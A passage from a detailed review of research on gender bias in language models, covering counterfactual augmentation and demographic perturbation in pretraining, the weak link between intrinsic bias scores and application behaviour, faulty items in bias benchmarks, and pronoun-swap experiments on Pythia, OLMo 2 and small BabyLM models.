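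The labels in the fine-tuning data may matter too. Most surgeons in the Bias-in-Bios biographies are men, so a classifier gains accuracy by relearning the link between surgeons and men. Gender seldom helps a classifier decide whether two questions are duplicates. This would explain why swapped pretraining had a lasting effect on sentence similarity in Webster and colleagues' study and on duplicate questions in the FairBERTa study, but not on Bias-in-Bios. However, when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the bias of pretrained RoBERTa hardly changed, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. They point out that balancing the counts doesn't change the wording of the biographies.

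### Whether bias scores predict behaviour

A lower score on an intrinsic bias test does not reliably mean fairer behaviour, so it cannot replace testing each application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared WEAT scores for word embeddings with the bias of systems that used those embeddings, in several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases there was no correlation or a negative one. The team advises researchers to stop using WEAT to judge models and to build tests for particular applications instead.

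The two measures may have covered different biases. A WEAT test about careers and families, for example, has no obvious connection with hate speech. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word sets taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference on WinoBias, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of 0 did not mean the system was unbiased, because the gap on WinoBias was still about 10 F1 points.

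*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the relationship between intrinsic measures and application bias depends on the dataset. One intrinsic measure correlated strongly with application bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when they calculated it on WinoBias sentences instead. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) attribute the mismatch to social biases in a task's training examples and their human-assigned labels, which fits what Steed and colleagues found for biographies. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still warns that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

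Intrinsic tests also give conflicting results, as they did for FairBERTa. Tokpo and colleagues ran one test in two directions on the ALBERT model pretrained on swapped text and got opposite results. The bias score improved from 0.87 to 0.65 when they compared the probabilities of gendered words given a stereotyped word, but worsened from 0.45 to 0.77 when they compared the probabilities of stereotyped words given a gendered word.

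### Flawed test sentences

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined the individual items in bias tests. The title comes from a StereoSet item, classed as a test of racial bias, that opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon and offers continuations about an exchange student. Four of the researchers drew up a list of problems and checked a random sample of 100 pairs from each test for them. For Winogender, they checked all 120 templates.

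| Test | No problems found | No problems except basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choose the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, syntax | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The basic errors include typos and pairs of sentences that differ in more than one way. Other problems are more serious. In one CrowS-Pairs item, the model has to choose whether a Scottish or an American horse would win a race. In another, it has to choose between "poor" and "rich" to describe Vince in a sentence that includes the words "so he had very little money". Any competent model will prefer "poor", and the scoring rule counts that as a stereotype. With enough items like this, a model would look more biased because it understood English better.

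These percentages are rough. With a sample of 100, the true figure for CrowS-Pairs could be from about 1% to 9%, and the researchers judged the items against their own list of faults. A faulty item can also still help detect a stereotype, as a misspelt sentence about women and mathematics might. A defender of the tests could also argue that comparing two models remains fair because both are tested on the same bad items.

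Comparing models on CrowS-Pairs remains fair when few of its pairs respond to stereotypes, but the comparison becomes much less sensitive. Suppose that only a fifth of the 262 gender pairs respond, and that pretraining on swapped text flips the model's preference in a tenth of those. The score would fall by two points, or about five pairs, which is far too few to distinguish from chance, so a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. The occupation tests, written by researchers, are more reliable than those written by crowdworkers, so the Winogender results for the 25 BERT seeds are more trustworthy than any CrowS-Pairs score for FairBERTa.

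Newer work has mostly confirmed the criticism. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) cautions that high CrowS-Pairs scores may come from the dataset's design more than from the models. The faults can be repaired, but this takes manual work. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a version of StereoSet for Bangla, corrected five kinds of fault by hand and kept only sentences on which at least three annotators agreed. The most common fault, found in 58 sentences, was a comparison between unrelated groups or attributes.

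### Bias in sentences without gendered associations

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, looked for bias where there should be no stereotype at all. They used word counts from the Pile, a large public corpus, to find words that occur about equally often with each gender. For a word w, the lean is

$$\delta(w)=\log\frac{p(w,\text{she})}{p(w)\,p(\text{she})}-\log\frac{p(w,\text{he})}{p(w)\,p(\text{he})}$$

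where p(w, she) is the probability of finding the word and "she" close together. A positive value means that the word leans female. The team chose 500 words with values near 0, had ChatGPT write sentences around them, and discarded any sentence that contained a word with a strong lean. An example is "We appreciate that she's here", paired with the same sentence about "he". They also took the sentences from WinoBias and Winogender that passed the same filter.

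They counted a model as fair on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, roughly a split of 62 to 38. Unlike CrowS-Pairs, this rule doesn't count near-ties as bias. The 28 autoregressive models they tested, including versions of Pythia and OLMo, were fair on only 9% to 41% of the sentences without gendered associations, depending on the model and the test. For the sentence about appreciation, 22 of the 28 gave the version with "he" a higher probability. Making the filter stricter hardly changed the results.

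Belem and colleagues infer that gender-related words can't be the only source of bias. Some of the remaining bias may simply reflect how common each pronoun is, which their formula corrects for. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 uses of "he" and 1,000 of "she", and "time" occurs near 10% of each. The lean of "time" is then exactly 0, even though it occurs near "he" 200 times and near "she" only 100 times. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would make "he" twice as probable as "she" and fail the test. This would also explain why the stricter filter made no difference.

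If this is right, pretraining on swapped text should help more here than on tests of stereotypes. Two-sided CDA balances the two pronouns across the whole corpus, so it should also remove the general preference for "he". None of the 28 models was pretrained this way, so the prediction is untested.

### What a GLUE average can hide

Most GLUE questions have nothing to do with gender. If swapped text harmed a model only where a sentence mentions a woman or an occupation, the other questions would dilute the damage. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* argues that this has led researchers to underestimate it. The study applied CDA to BERT during fine-tuning, then scored the questions with female, male and occupational words separately. These are the changes in score, in points:

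| Task | Questions with female words | Change, all questions | Change, female words | Change, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 174 of 1,043 | −1.36 | −3.42 | −1.45 |
| SST-2 | 187 of 872 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| STS-B | 513 of 1,500 | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.10 |
| QQP | 7,415 of 40,430 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| QNLI | 2,149 of 5,463 | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.27 |
| RTE | 113 of 277 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.13 |

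CDA lowered the average score across all nine GLUE tasks by 1.0 points on the full test, 1.6 on questions with female words and 1.1 on questions about occupations. The loss was larger on questions with female words in every task, though the difference was negligible on RTE. CDA also lowered scores more than increased dropout or a method that separates occupations from gender inside the model.

The figures may be unreliable, partly because the study gives no error margins. It also counts male words in 269 of the 277 RTE questions, while Qian and colleagues' perturber found a reference to a person that it could change in only 47% of them. A search that matched "he" inside "the" would produce a count like that. If the groups contain many irrelevant sentences, the true loss on sentences about people could be larger than reported. The 2.71-point fall on WNLI questions about occupations is also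 hard to explain, because there are only six such questions and each answer is worth 16.7 points.

A second experiment in the same study is more persuasive. The researchers swapped the gender in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and compared the results on the three largest tasks. On questions with female, male or occupational words, the loss grew as they swapped more, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference. On the full QQP and MNLI tests, the loss went up and down without a clear trend.

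None of this shows that perturbed pretraining does the same harm, because the swaps were in BERT's fine-tuning data. But a small average loss on any GLUE task could hide a larger loss on some of its examples. At 160GB, FairBERTa scored 0.35 points below RoBERTa on QQP. If the whole loss fell on the 18% of questions with female words, the score on those questions would be 1.9 points lower. FairBERTa is public, so anyone could check this by scoring those questions separately, which would take almost no compute compared with pretraining.

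### More accurate, with more false alarms

Hate-speech detection gives a clear example of a better average with worse treatment of harmless text. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained classifiers on posts that people had edited just enough to reverse the label, so that a sexist post became a harmless one. They then tested them on posts that mention women or minority groups. These are the results for BERT, before and after adding the edited posts:

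| Task and test posts | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |

F1 improved in every test, but false alarms increased in three of the four. On the sexism tweets, the new classifier caught about 365 more sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. Some of this change is just the classifier flagging more posts of every kind. The people wrongly flagged may be those describing their own experience of abuse, since they use the same words as their abusers. The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, a set of test cases that researchers wrote to expose common mistakes, where the edited posts helped BERT classify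 sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

Edits that changed the identity words themselves were the most likely to cause false alarms. If replacing "women" turns a sexist post into a harmless one, the classifier learns to treat the word "women" as a sign of sexism. Demographic perturbation keeps the label the same when the group changes, so it teaches the opposite. Sen and colleagues' result therefore shows a risk of fine-tuning on data with reversed labels and is not evidence against perturbed pretraining. When Tokpo and colleagues swapped gender in the toxic comments in their data and kept the labels, the gap in false positives between comments about women and men shrank from 0.118 to 0.065 for BERT and from 0.115 to 0.029 for ALBERT.

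## Pronoun swaps in the pretraining of autoregressive models, 2023–2025

BERT, ALBERT and FairBERTa, the large models pretrained on swapped text between 2020 and 2022, are all masked models, whereas today's chatbots are autoregressive. Two later studies changed pronouns during part of the pretraining of autoregressive models with up to 7 billion parameters. Both found less gender bias on their tests. But neither team trained a model from scratch on balanced text, and a model that simply favors "she" can score as unbiased on one of the tests.

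### Repeating the end of Pythia's training

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained them all on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Researchers can therefore restart training from a checkpoint and change the text that follows while keeping everything else the same.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) took models of four sizes back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The altered text made up 7% of training, or about 10,000 of the 143,000 steps. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried altering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. They don't report what share of the tokens they changed, but it must have been small. In a later experiment on OLMo 2, changing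 pronouns in 12% of the documents altered only 0.6% of the tokens.

This design avoids the mismatch between old and new text that worsened GPT-2's perplexity when researchers trained it further. The retrained Pythia models processed the same documents as the originals for the same number of steps, so the pronouns were the only deliberate difference. Repeating only the last part of training also saves computation. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours, so repeating 7% of it would take about 2,300.

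### Bias and accuracy in the retrained models

Biderman and colleagues adapted WinoBias for autoregressive models. For example, they gave the model a sentence about a mover who "asked the librarian where the books were", then asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of items on which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability, and they treat 0.5 as unbiased.

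The score fell at all four sizes. The largest model's score fell from above 0.5 to below it, so its answers went from mostly following the stereotypes to mostly contradicting them. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact values.

Scores on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Biderman and colleagues used a revised version of the test that corrects many of the faulty sentences. *BLOOM* (2022), a report on an open multilingual model evaluated on the same test, lists 321 gender items, implying a standard error of about 2.8 points. It also cautions that scores on the revised version are hard to compare with other CrowS-Pairs results.

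To check whether retraining had harmed the models, the team measured accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test. They found no major drop, but again did not give the retrained models' scores. The table gives scores for the ordinary models trained on the full Pile, whereas the pronoun experiment used versions trained on a copy with near-duplicates removed. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence, so guessing would score about 50%.

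| Pythia model | Training repeated with feminine pronouns | LAMBADA, ordinary model | WinoGrande, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | last 7% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| 410 million | last 7% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| 1.4 billion | last 7% or 21% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| 6.9 billion | last 7% | 67.3% | 60.9% |

LAMBADA is a weak check on this change because the last word is usually a noun or a name. A model that has just trained on billions of tokens without "he" will probably be worse at predicting "he" in ordinary text, but its LAMBADA score would hardly change and its perplexity would rise only slightly. If masculine pronouns are 1% of ordinary text and the model gives each one a tenth of its former probability, perplexity rises by a factor of 10^0.01, or about 2%.

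The WinoGrande scores suggest that the smaller models could barely work out who or what a sentence refers to. Their WinoBias scores therefore probably reflect associations between pronouns and occupations more than any understanding of the sentence.

### Why a lower score can mislead

The replacement changed "he" to "she" but left "she" unchanged, so the altered text is not balanced between the genders. It also left names and nouns alone, so "John lost his keys" would become "John lost her keys".

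Suppose that 10% of the pronouns used for engineers are feminine, and 90% of those used for nurses. Different ways of changing the text have these effects:

| Training text | Engineers called "she" | Nurses called "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Original plus swapped copy (two-sided CDA) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Every pronoun swapped (one-sided CDA) | 90% | 10% | −80 points |
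| Masculine pronouns made feminine (Pythia) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Pythia's altered text does not reverse the stereotype, as one-sided CDA does. It removes the difference between the occupations by making everyone female. Now suppose, very roughly, that the retrained model's preference is a weighted average of the old text and the new, with weight w on the new:

$$P(\text{she}\mid\text{engineer})=0.1+0.9w,\qquad P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})=0.9+0.1w$$

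At w = 0.5, the model gives "she" a probability of 55% for an engineer and 95% for a nurse, so it would predict "her" for both. About half of the occupations in WinoBias are typically female, so it would score about 0.5, which counts as unbiased, even though half of the original 80-point difference would remain.

The fall in the WinoBias score could therefore come from weaker stereotypes, from a general preference for "she", or from both. Separate scores for typically male and typically female occupations would help distinguish these explanations. Belem and colleagues collected sentences without gendered associations, which could measure the general preference directly.

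CrowS-Pairs has the same problem. If a model always preferred the sentence about a woman, its score would equal the percentage of stereotyped sentences that are about women, regardless of how strongly the model associates women with particular traits.

A simple average can't explain why the largest model fell below 0.5, because averaging would always leave nurses at least as likely as engineers to be "she". Training may have overcorrected the model, since it changes a model most when the model gave the correct word a low probability, and "she" is less probable for an engineer than for a nurse. Prompt wording or chance could also have contributed. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. A model that contradicts stereotypes more often than it follows them is still biased by this measure.

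The abstract of *Pythia* presents the experiment as a case study in reducing gender bias, but the retrained models are not meant for practical use. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia, advises using the retrained 1.4-billion-parameter model only to study how pronouns influence language models.

Biderman and colleagues do not mention repeating the altered training, and they leave open whether the fluctuations in CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect real changes in bias. When van der Wal and colleagues later trained more Pythia models with different seeds, the general preference for male words appeared suddenly between about steps 100 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training, as the models learned grammatical gender. The pronoun experiment started about 130,000 steps later, so it shows that pronoun preferences remain easy to change at the end of training, but not what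 a model would learn if the text were balanced from the beginning.

### Targeted swaps near the start of OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed far fewer pronouns, and did so near the start of training. They used the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. Ask the model which profession the pronoun refers to in each of the 783 sentence pairs in WinoBias.
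2. Select the pairs on which the model is right when the pronoun fits the stereotype and wrong when it doesn't.
3. Find the training documents that mention the professions in those pairs. For typically male professions, change the masculine pronouns in these documents to feminine ones. For typically female professions, do the opposite in a separate experiment.
4. Return to the checkpoint just before those documents and repeat that stretch of training, which was 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

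They ran each experiment three times and also retrained the models three times on the original text as a control. The last column below shows how much the accuracy gap changes if one of the model's answers changes.

| Model and professions | Selected pairs | Steps repeated | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Worth of one answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, typically male | 82 | 5,500–6,000 | 12.1% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
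| 1 billion, typically female | 91 | 5,500–6,000 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| 7 billion, typically male | 29 | 2,000–2,150 | 7.7% | 0.4% | 3.4 |
| 7 billion, typically female | 18 | 2,000–2,150 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 5.6 |

After the swaps, both models had a smaller accuracy gap than in the control between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that break it. This was true for both kinds of profession. The smaller model had more bias and improved more. As with Pythia, the paper shows the size of the change only in a chart.

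This test is better suited to the question than the one used for Pythia. The sentence already contains the pronoun and the model chooses the profession, so a general preference for "she" can't determine the answer. The experiment also reduced bias in both directions, which an increase in feminine pronouns alone could not do.

However, Nadkarni and colleagues matched documents crudely, without checking whether a pronoun referred to the profession. If an article about a male politician mentioned a developer once, every "he" in it would become "she". Many of the swaps therefore probably had nothing to do with the professions being tested, which may have weakened the effect.

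### Choosing items on which the model is already biased

Selecting the most biased items makes a test more sensitive, because there is more bias to remove, but it also exaggerates the initial bias. In every selected pair, the model answered correctly with one pronoun and incorrectly with the other, so the gap at selection is 100 points by definition. Some of those answers were near-ties decided by chance, and they would change if the training were repeated, even without pronoun swaps.

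Another experiment in the same study shows how large this effect can be. Nadkarni and colleagues selected science and general-knowledge questions that a checkpoint had answered correctly, then retrained the model on the same text in the same order. The retrained models answered 78% to 90% of those questions correctly. The researchers attribute the variation to small differences in how the calculations run across many GPUs. The control matters because a comparison with the original 100-point gap would have attributed to the swaps changes that also happen without them.

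The control may not remove the problem completely. Suppose altering the text disturbs the model enough that it guesses on a fifth of the selected pairs. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 90% on the sentences that fit the stereotype and rise from 0% to 10% on the others. The gap would shrink by 20 points even though the model had learned nothing about the professions. Retraining on the original text causes some such disturbance, but changing thousands of pronouns could cause more. A stronger control would change the same number of pronouns in documents that don't mention the selected professions.

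Results for the WinoBias pairs outside the two selected groups (610 for the smaller model and 736 for the larger) would also show whether the swaps created new errors in the opposite direction. In their experiments on factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues found that performance on unselected items hardly changed. But they report no measure of general accuracy for the pronoun swaps, so the study doesn't show whether the models lost any ability.

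Nadkarni and colleagues also tested the models immediately after the altered text. Ordinary training would then continue for far longer on text with the original imbalance, and the old associations could return. They acknowledge that such localised changes are weak evidence about the finished model. They suggest that their interventions had only a partial effect because the models had already learned from earlier, unaltered documents. In the Pythia experiment, the altered text came last, so the model could not relearn the old associations from later text.

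### Whether the training objective changes gender bias

The results for BERT and FairBERTa might not carry over to autoregressive models if the training objective itself affects bias. Comparing BERT with GPT-2 can't isolate the effect of the objective, because their training text also differs. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training one masked and one autoregressive model on the same text at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of these models, called Ettin, processed about 2 trillion tokens, and the two largest about a third as many. None of the text was demographically perturbed.

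The researchers removed the pronoun from Winogender sentences and tested whether each model favoured a male, female or neutral one. The masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the autoregressive models did. Both kinds favoured male pronouns over female ones, the autoregressive models slightly more strongly. Larger autoregressive models chose female pronouns more often, but the trend was less regular among the masked models.

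Weller and colleagues attribute the difference in neutral pronouns to the training objective. But the masked models also had the advantage of using the words after the blank. The tests also differed. The researchers had the masked models fill in a blank but compared whole-sentence probabilities for the autoregressive models.

The team also ran the usual Winogender coreference test. They report accuracy separately for 240 sentences with "he" or "she" in which following the stereotype gives the wrong answer. Subtracting these from the totals gives the accuracy on the 240 matching sentences in which the stereotype gives the right answer:

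| Parameters | Masked, stereotype misleads | Masked, stereotype helps | Autoregressive, stereotype misleads | Autoregressive, stereotype helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| 32 million | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 68 million | 56.7% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| 150 million | 57.5% | 57.5% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| 400 million | 69.2% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
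| 1 billion | 65.8% | 67.5% | 52.1% | 60.0% |

The autoregressive models have the larger gap at every size. At 1 billion parameters, the gap is 7.9 points for the autoregressive model and 1.7 for the masked one. Each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so no single row is convincing, but the difference is in the same direction in every row. The larger masked models were also much better at the task, which may be why they depended less on stereotypes.

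Weller and colleagues then trained each model further with the other objective, using up to 50 billion tokens. The gap shrank at all six sizes when autoregressive models learned to fill in hidden words, and grew at the four largest sizes when masked models learned to predict the next word. These results are consistent with the objective affecting the gap, but the researchers also switched to the test procedure for the new type of model, which could also explain the changes.

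Because of these differences, perturbed text may not have the same effect on both kinds of model. Training an Ettin pair on perturbed text would test this directly. This is feasible because the original training text and its order are public, and the smallest models took about six days to train on four GPUs.

### Current large models

Evidence that developers of current large models use demographic perturbation in pretraining is hard to find. The closest example is from NVIDIA. In the documentation for one model, NVIDIA reports that about 12% of sampled training texts mention gender explicitly, and that texts mentioning only men significantly outnumber those mentioning only women. To reduce the imbalance, it recommends considering counterfactual data augmentation, bias audits and fine-tuning on balanced data. This recommendation does not show that NVIDIA augmented its own pretraining text.

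The same advice appears in documentation for other models. For one model, NVIDIA identifies an imbalance towards men in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and in a collection of news articles. For another, it reports that 64% to 99% of samples, depending on the source, don't explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. In two document collections, "White" accounts for 43% to 44% of the mentions of ethnicity. These figures come from samples of 3,000 texts per dataset.

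Pretraining now uses much more text than the earlier experiments did, but computation alone probably doesn't rule the method out. NVIDIA (2026) lists more than 20 trillion training tokens for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training it takes about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Running all of that text through Qian and colleagues' 406-million-parameter perturber would take about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 5% as many. The share of GPU time would be higher because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. But passages that don't mention people would need no rewriting, and swapping words by rule would take far less computation.

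Developers do change the demographic content of their training text when they filter out harmful material. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested seven filtering strategies and found that they affected women most, so these filters can make women less visible in the corpus. It also surveyed technical reports and found that developers of current models generally show little awareness of this problem. Swapping gender after filtering could restore the balance of pronouns without recovering the discarded information about women's lives.

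### Instruction tuning

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot partly through instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. Neither Biderman and colleagues nor Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the effect of their pronoun changes persists after instruction tuning. The studies of fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa don't answer this question, because their results conflict and they concern classifiers trained for one task. Instruction tuning covers many tasks and usually includes examples of how to avoid offensive or stereotyped answers.

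Those examples could also make any remaining effect hard to detect. If instruction tuning teaches both an ordinary model and one pretrained on perturbed text to write "they" for an unknown engineer, the two will get similar scores on a simple pronoun test. They might still differ in longer texts, such as stories or job references, where the model makes many small choices about how to describe someone.

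A basic test would require few resources because the retrained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and its ordinary counterpart are both public. Researchers could tune both on the same instructions with several seeds and compare them before and after tuning. This would show whether a change made in pretraining lasts, but not whether balanced pretraining produces a fairer chatbot, because the retrained model learned from text in which every "he" had become "she".

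## Repeating the pretraining experiments on small models, 2026

Pretraining is so expensive that few researchers could repeat the BERT and FairBERTa experiments or add the missing controls. Trhlik and colleagues did both with models small enough to pretrain from scratch several times. Swapped text lowered the models' bias scores and had reduced their performance only slightly by the end of training. Text from Qian and colleagues' perturber lowered bias further and slightly improved performance. The study also included a control for the extra sentences that CDA adds to a corpus.

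### Models trained on a child's worth of words

The models come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that children encounter fewer words than that by age 13, while current models train on trillions. The competition accepts any kind of model, but Trhlik and colleagues chose masked language models as a stand-in for BERT. They used the 2023 corpus, more than half of which is transcribed speech.

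LTG-BERT, the best masked model in the competition, trains for 1,500 passes over the corpus and takes about as much computation as BERT. The experiments therefore used LTG-Baseline, a version that trains for only 20 passes. One pretraining run takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

A small model standing in for a larger one also needs to learn similar biases. Words for men are twice as common as words for women in the BabyLM corpus, and 1.4 times as common in the team's reconstruction of BERT's corpus. References to race are much rarer. Words for Black people make up 0.035% of the BabyLM corpus, or roughly 35,000 words, so the small models have few chances to learn racial stereotypes.

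### How closely the small models follow BERT

Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.981 between the way LTG-Baseline and BERT respond to bias-reduction methods. It seems to rest on only eight treatments:

- three that remove gender or race information from a finished model's representations
- CDA for gender and CDA for race, both as extra training
- counterfactual substitution
- a training penalty for stereotyped pronoun choices
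- increased dropout

For each treatment, the team measured the change in performance, ΔP, and the change in bias, ΔB, in both models. They then calculated a canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sum of BERT's two changes that best matches a weighted sum of the small model's:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \operatorname{corr}\left(a_1\Delta P_{\text{BERT}}+a_2\Delta B_{\text{BERT}},\ b_1\Delta P_{\text{small}}+b_2\Delta B_{\text{small}}\right)$$

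Because the method chooses the weights that give the highest correlation, it produces high values even from random numbers. If the changes were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation across eight points would average about 0.68 and exceed 0.93 one time in 20. A value of 0.981 would occur less than one time in 200, so the similarity is probably real, although the eight treatments overlap and are not fully independent. The fully trained LTG-BERT had a correlation of 0.796 with BERT, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

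The exact figure is less reliable because Trhlik and colleagues had only two observations per variable. Textbooks recommend 10 to 42 for this method, according to *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, a study of brain scans. That study found a canonical correlation of 0.99 that fell to about 0 on held-out data, though it used far more variables than Trhlik and colleagues did. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* reports that the number of observations per variable alone predicted most of the variation in the strength of 100 published canonical correlations.

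The value can also be high when the bias scores don't match, since the weights can favour performance. The small model is meant to stand in for a large one when the pretraining corpus changes, but all eight treatments altered finished models, so they don't test whether the two respond alike to such changes. The evidence that they do is that the small models' results resemble those of the earlier, larger studies.

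### Swapped text and the duplication control

For the CDA experiment, the team added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. They compared all their models over the same 140,000 training steps so that the larger corpus would not lead to more training. Those steps cover the original corpus 20 times but the enlarged one fewer than 13 times. The CDA model therefore processed each sentence without a gendered word about 37% fewer times than the baseline did.

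The CDA model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first, but performed nearly as well as the baseline by the end. Its bias score stayed clearly lower. Trhlik and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact scores.

Either the swapped words or the repetition could have slowed learning. To test which did, the team pretrained another model on the original corpus plus copies of randomly chosen sentences, as many as CDA had added. This model showed the same drop in performance but only a small reduction in bias. Repeating sentences therefore seems to have slowed learning, while swapping words seems to have caused most of the bias reduction.

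The control also deals with a problem from Meade and colleagues' experiments, where ALBERT appeared less biased because it had become worse at language. Trhlik and colleagues found that performance and bias had a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models, so a drop in performance could lower the bias score by itself. But the control model had the same drop in performance and kept most of its bias, which means lost ability can't explain much of CDA's effect.

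The two corpora were not perfectly matched. CDA copies only sentences with gendered words, raising their share of the text from about 59% to 74%, whereas random copying leaves the mix of subjects unchanged. Sentences with gendered words are also probably longer than average, so the control may have added less text. Copying the same gendered sentences without swapping the words would have isolated the effect of the swap.

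### Four seeds

The team repeated the CDA run with four seeds and found only minor variation in bias and performance. This is reassuring after the large differences between seeds in BERT, but four runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be nearly four times the one observed.

They report no repeats of the baseline, the duplication control or the perturbation run. Comparing CDA with the baseline requires knowing how much each varies between runs. Aribandi and colleagues' figures for BERT Base imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, if the two scores vary independently. If LTG-Baseline varies as much, two models trained on the same text would often differ by two points.

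### Repeating perturbation augmentation

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used the perturber that Qian and colleagues had trained and released. Their procedure differed from the original in several ways:

| | FairBERTa | LTG-Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Passage length | 256 tokens, according to the paper | 128 tokens |
| Attributes changed | gender, race and age | gender and race |
| Words that can be changed | Qian and colleagues' own list | a noisier list taken from the perturber's training data |
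| If the passage comes back unchanged | no second attempt described | try another word |

They left out age because it produced more errors. In one of their examples, a conversation about a little girl called Catherine who has a ladybug becomes one about a boy called Cameron.

The perturber changed 84.9% of the passages, altering gender in 79.0% and race in only 5.9%. It changed someone's gender to non-binary or unspecified in 27.9% of all passages, to female in 26.8% and to male in 24.2%.

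Trhlik and colleagues say this procedure ensures an even distribution, but their figures suggest a smaller change. If the perturber was equally likely to choose either of the two other genders, about 39% of the people whose gender it changed were originally men, 32% women and 29% non-binary or unspecified. Afterwards the shares were 31%, 34% and 35%. Other people in the same passages kept their gender, so the distribution across the whole corpus changed less.

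The model pretrained on this text had a lower bias score than the CDA model and slightly better performance than the baseline. Trhlik and colleagues consider this a close reproduction of the FairBERTa results using roughly 800 times fewer GPU-hours. They suggest that the perturber reduces bias more than CDA does because its text is more varied and because it also changes references to race.

Race probably doesn't explain much of the difference, since it changed in so few passages. Another possible reason is that the perturber can reverse a stereotype, whereas CDA only balances it. Up to a point, reversals would push a bias score closer to 50 than balanced text would. They are more likely here than in FairBERTa's corpus, because a passage of 128 tokens mentions fewer people than one of 256.

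The experiment also can't show whether the perturber's better grammar helped, because the two corpora also differed in size, in the attributes changed and in whether they kept the original sentences. A fairer comparison would replace sentences with word-swapped versions and keep the corpus the same size.

The small gain in performance may not come from the demographic changes. Trhlik and colleagues think the perturber may have improved the word order of badly written sentences. To test this, researchers could have the perturber rewrite each passage while keeping the person's gender the same, then pretrain a model on the result. The gain could also be due to chance, since the team describes only one perturbation run.

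### Removing toxic sentences

The same corpus offered another possible source of bias. Despite being intended to resemble what children hear and read, it contains racist and sexualised language. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful, and the team found that most of a sample of 200 deserved the label. They pretrained three more models:

| Change to the corpus | Performance | Bias |
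|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the toxic sentences | slight gain | small reduction |
| Remove the toxic sentences | slight loss | clear reduction |
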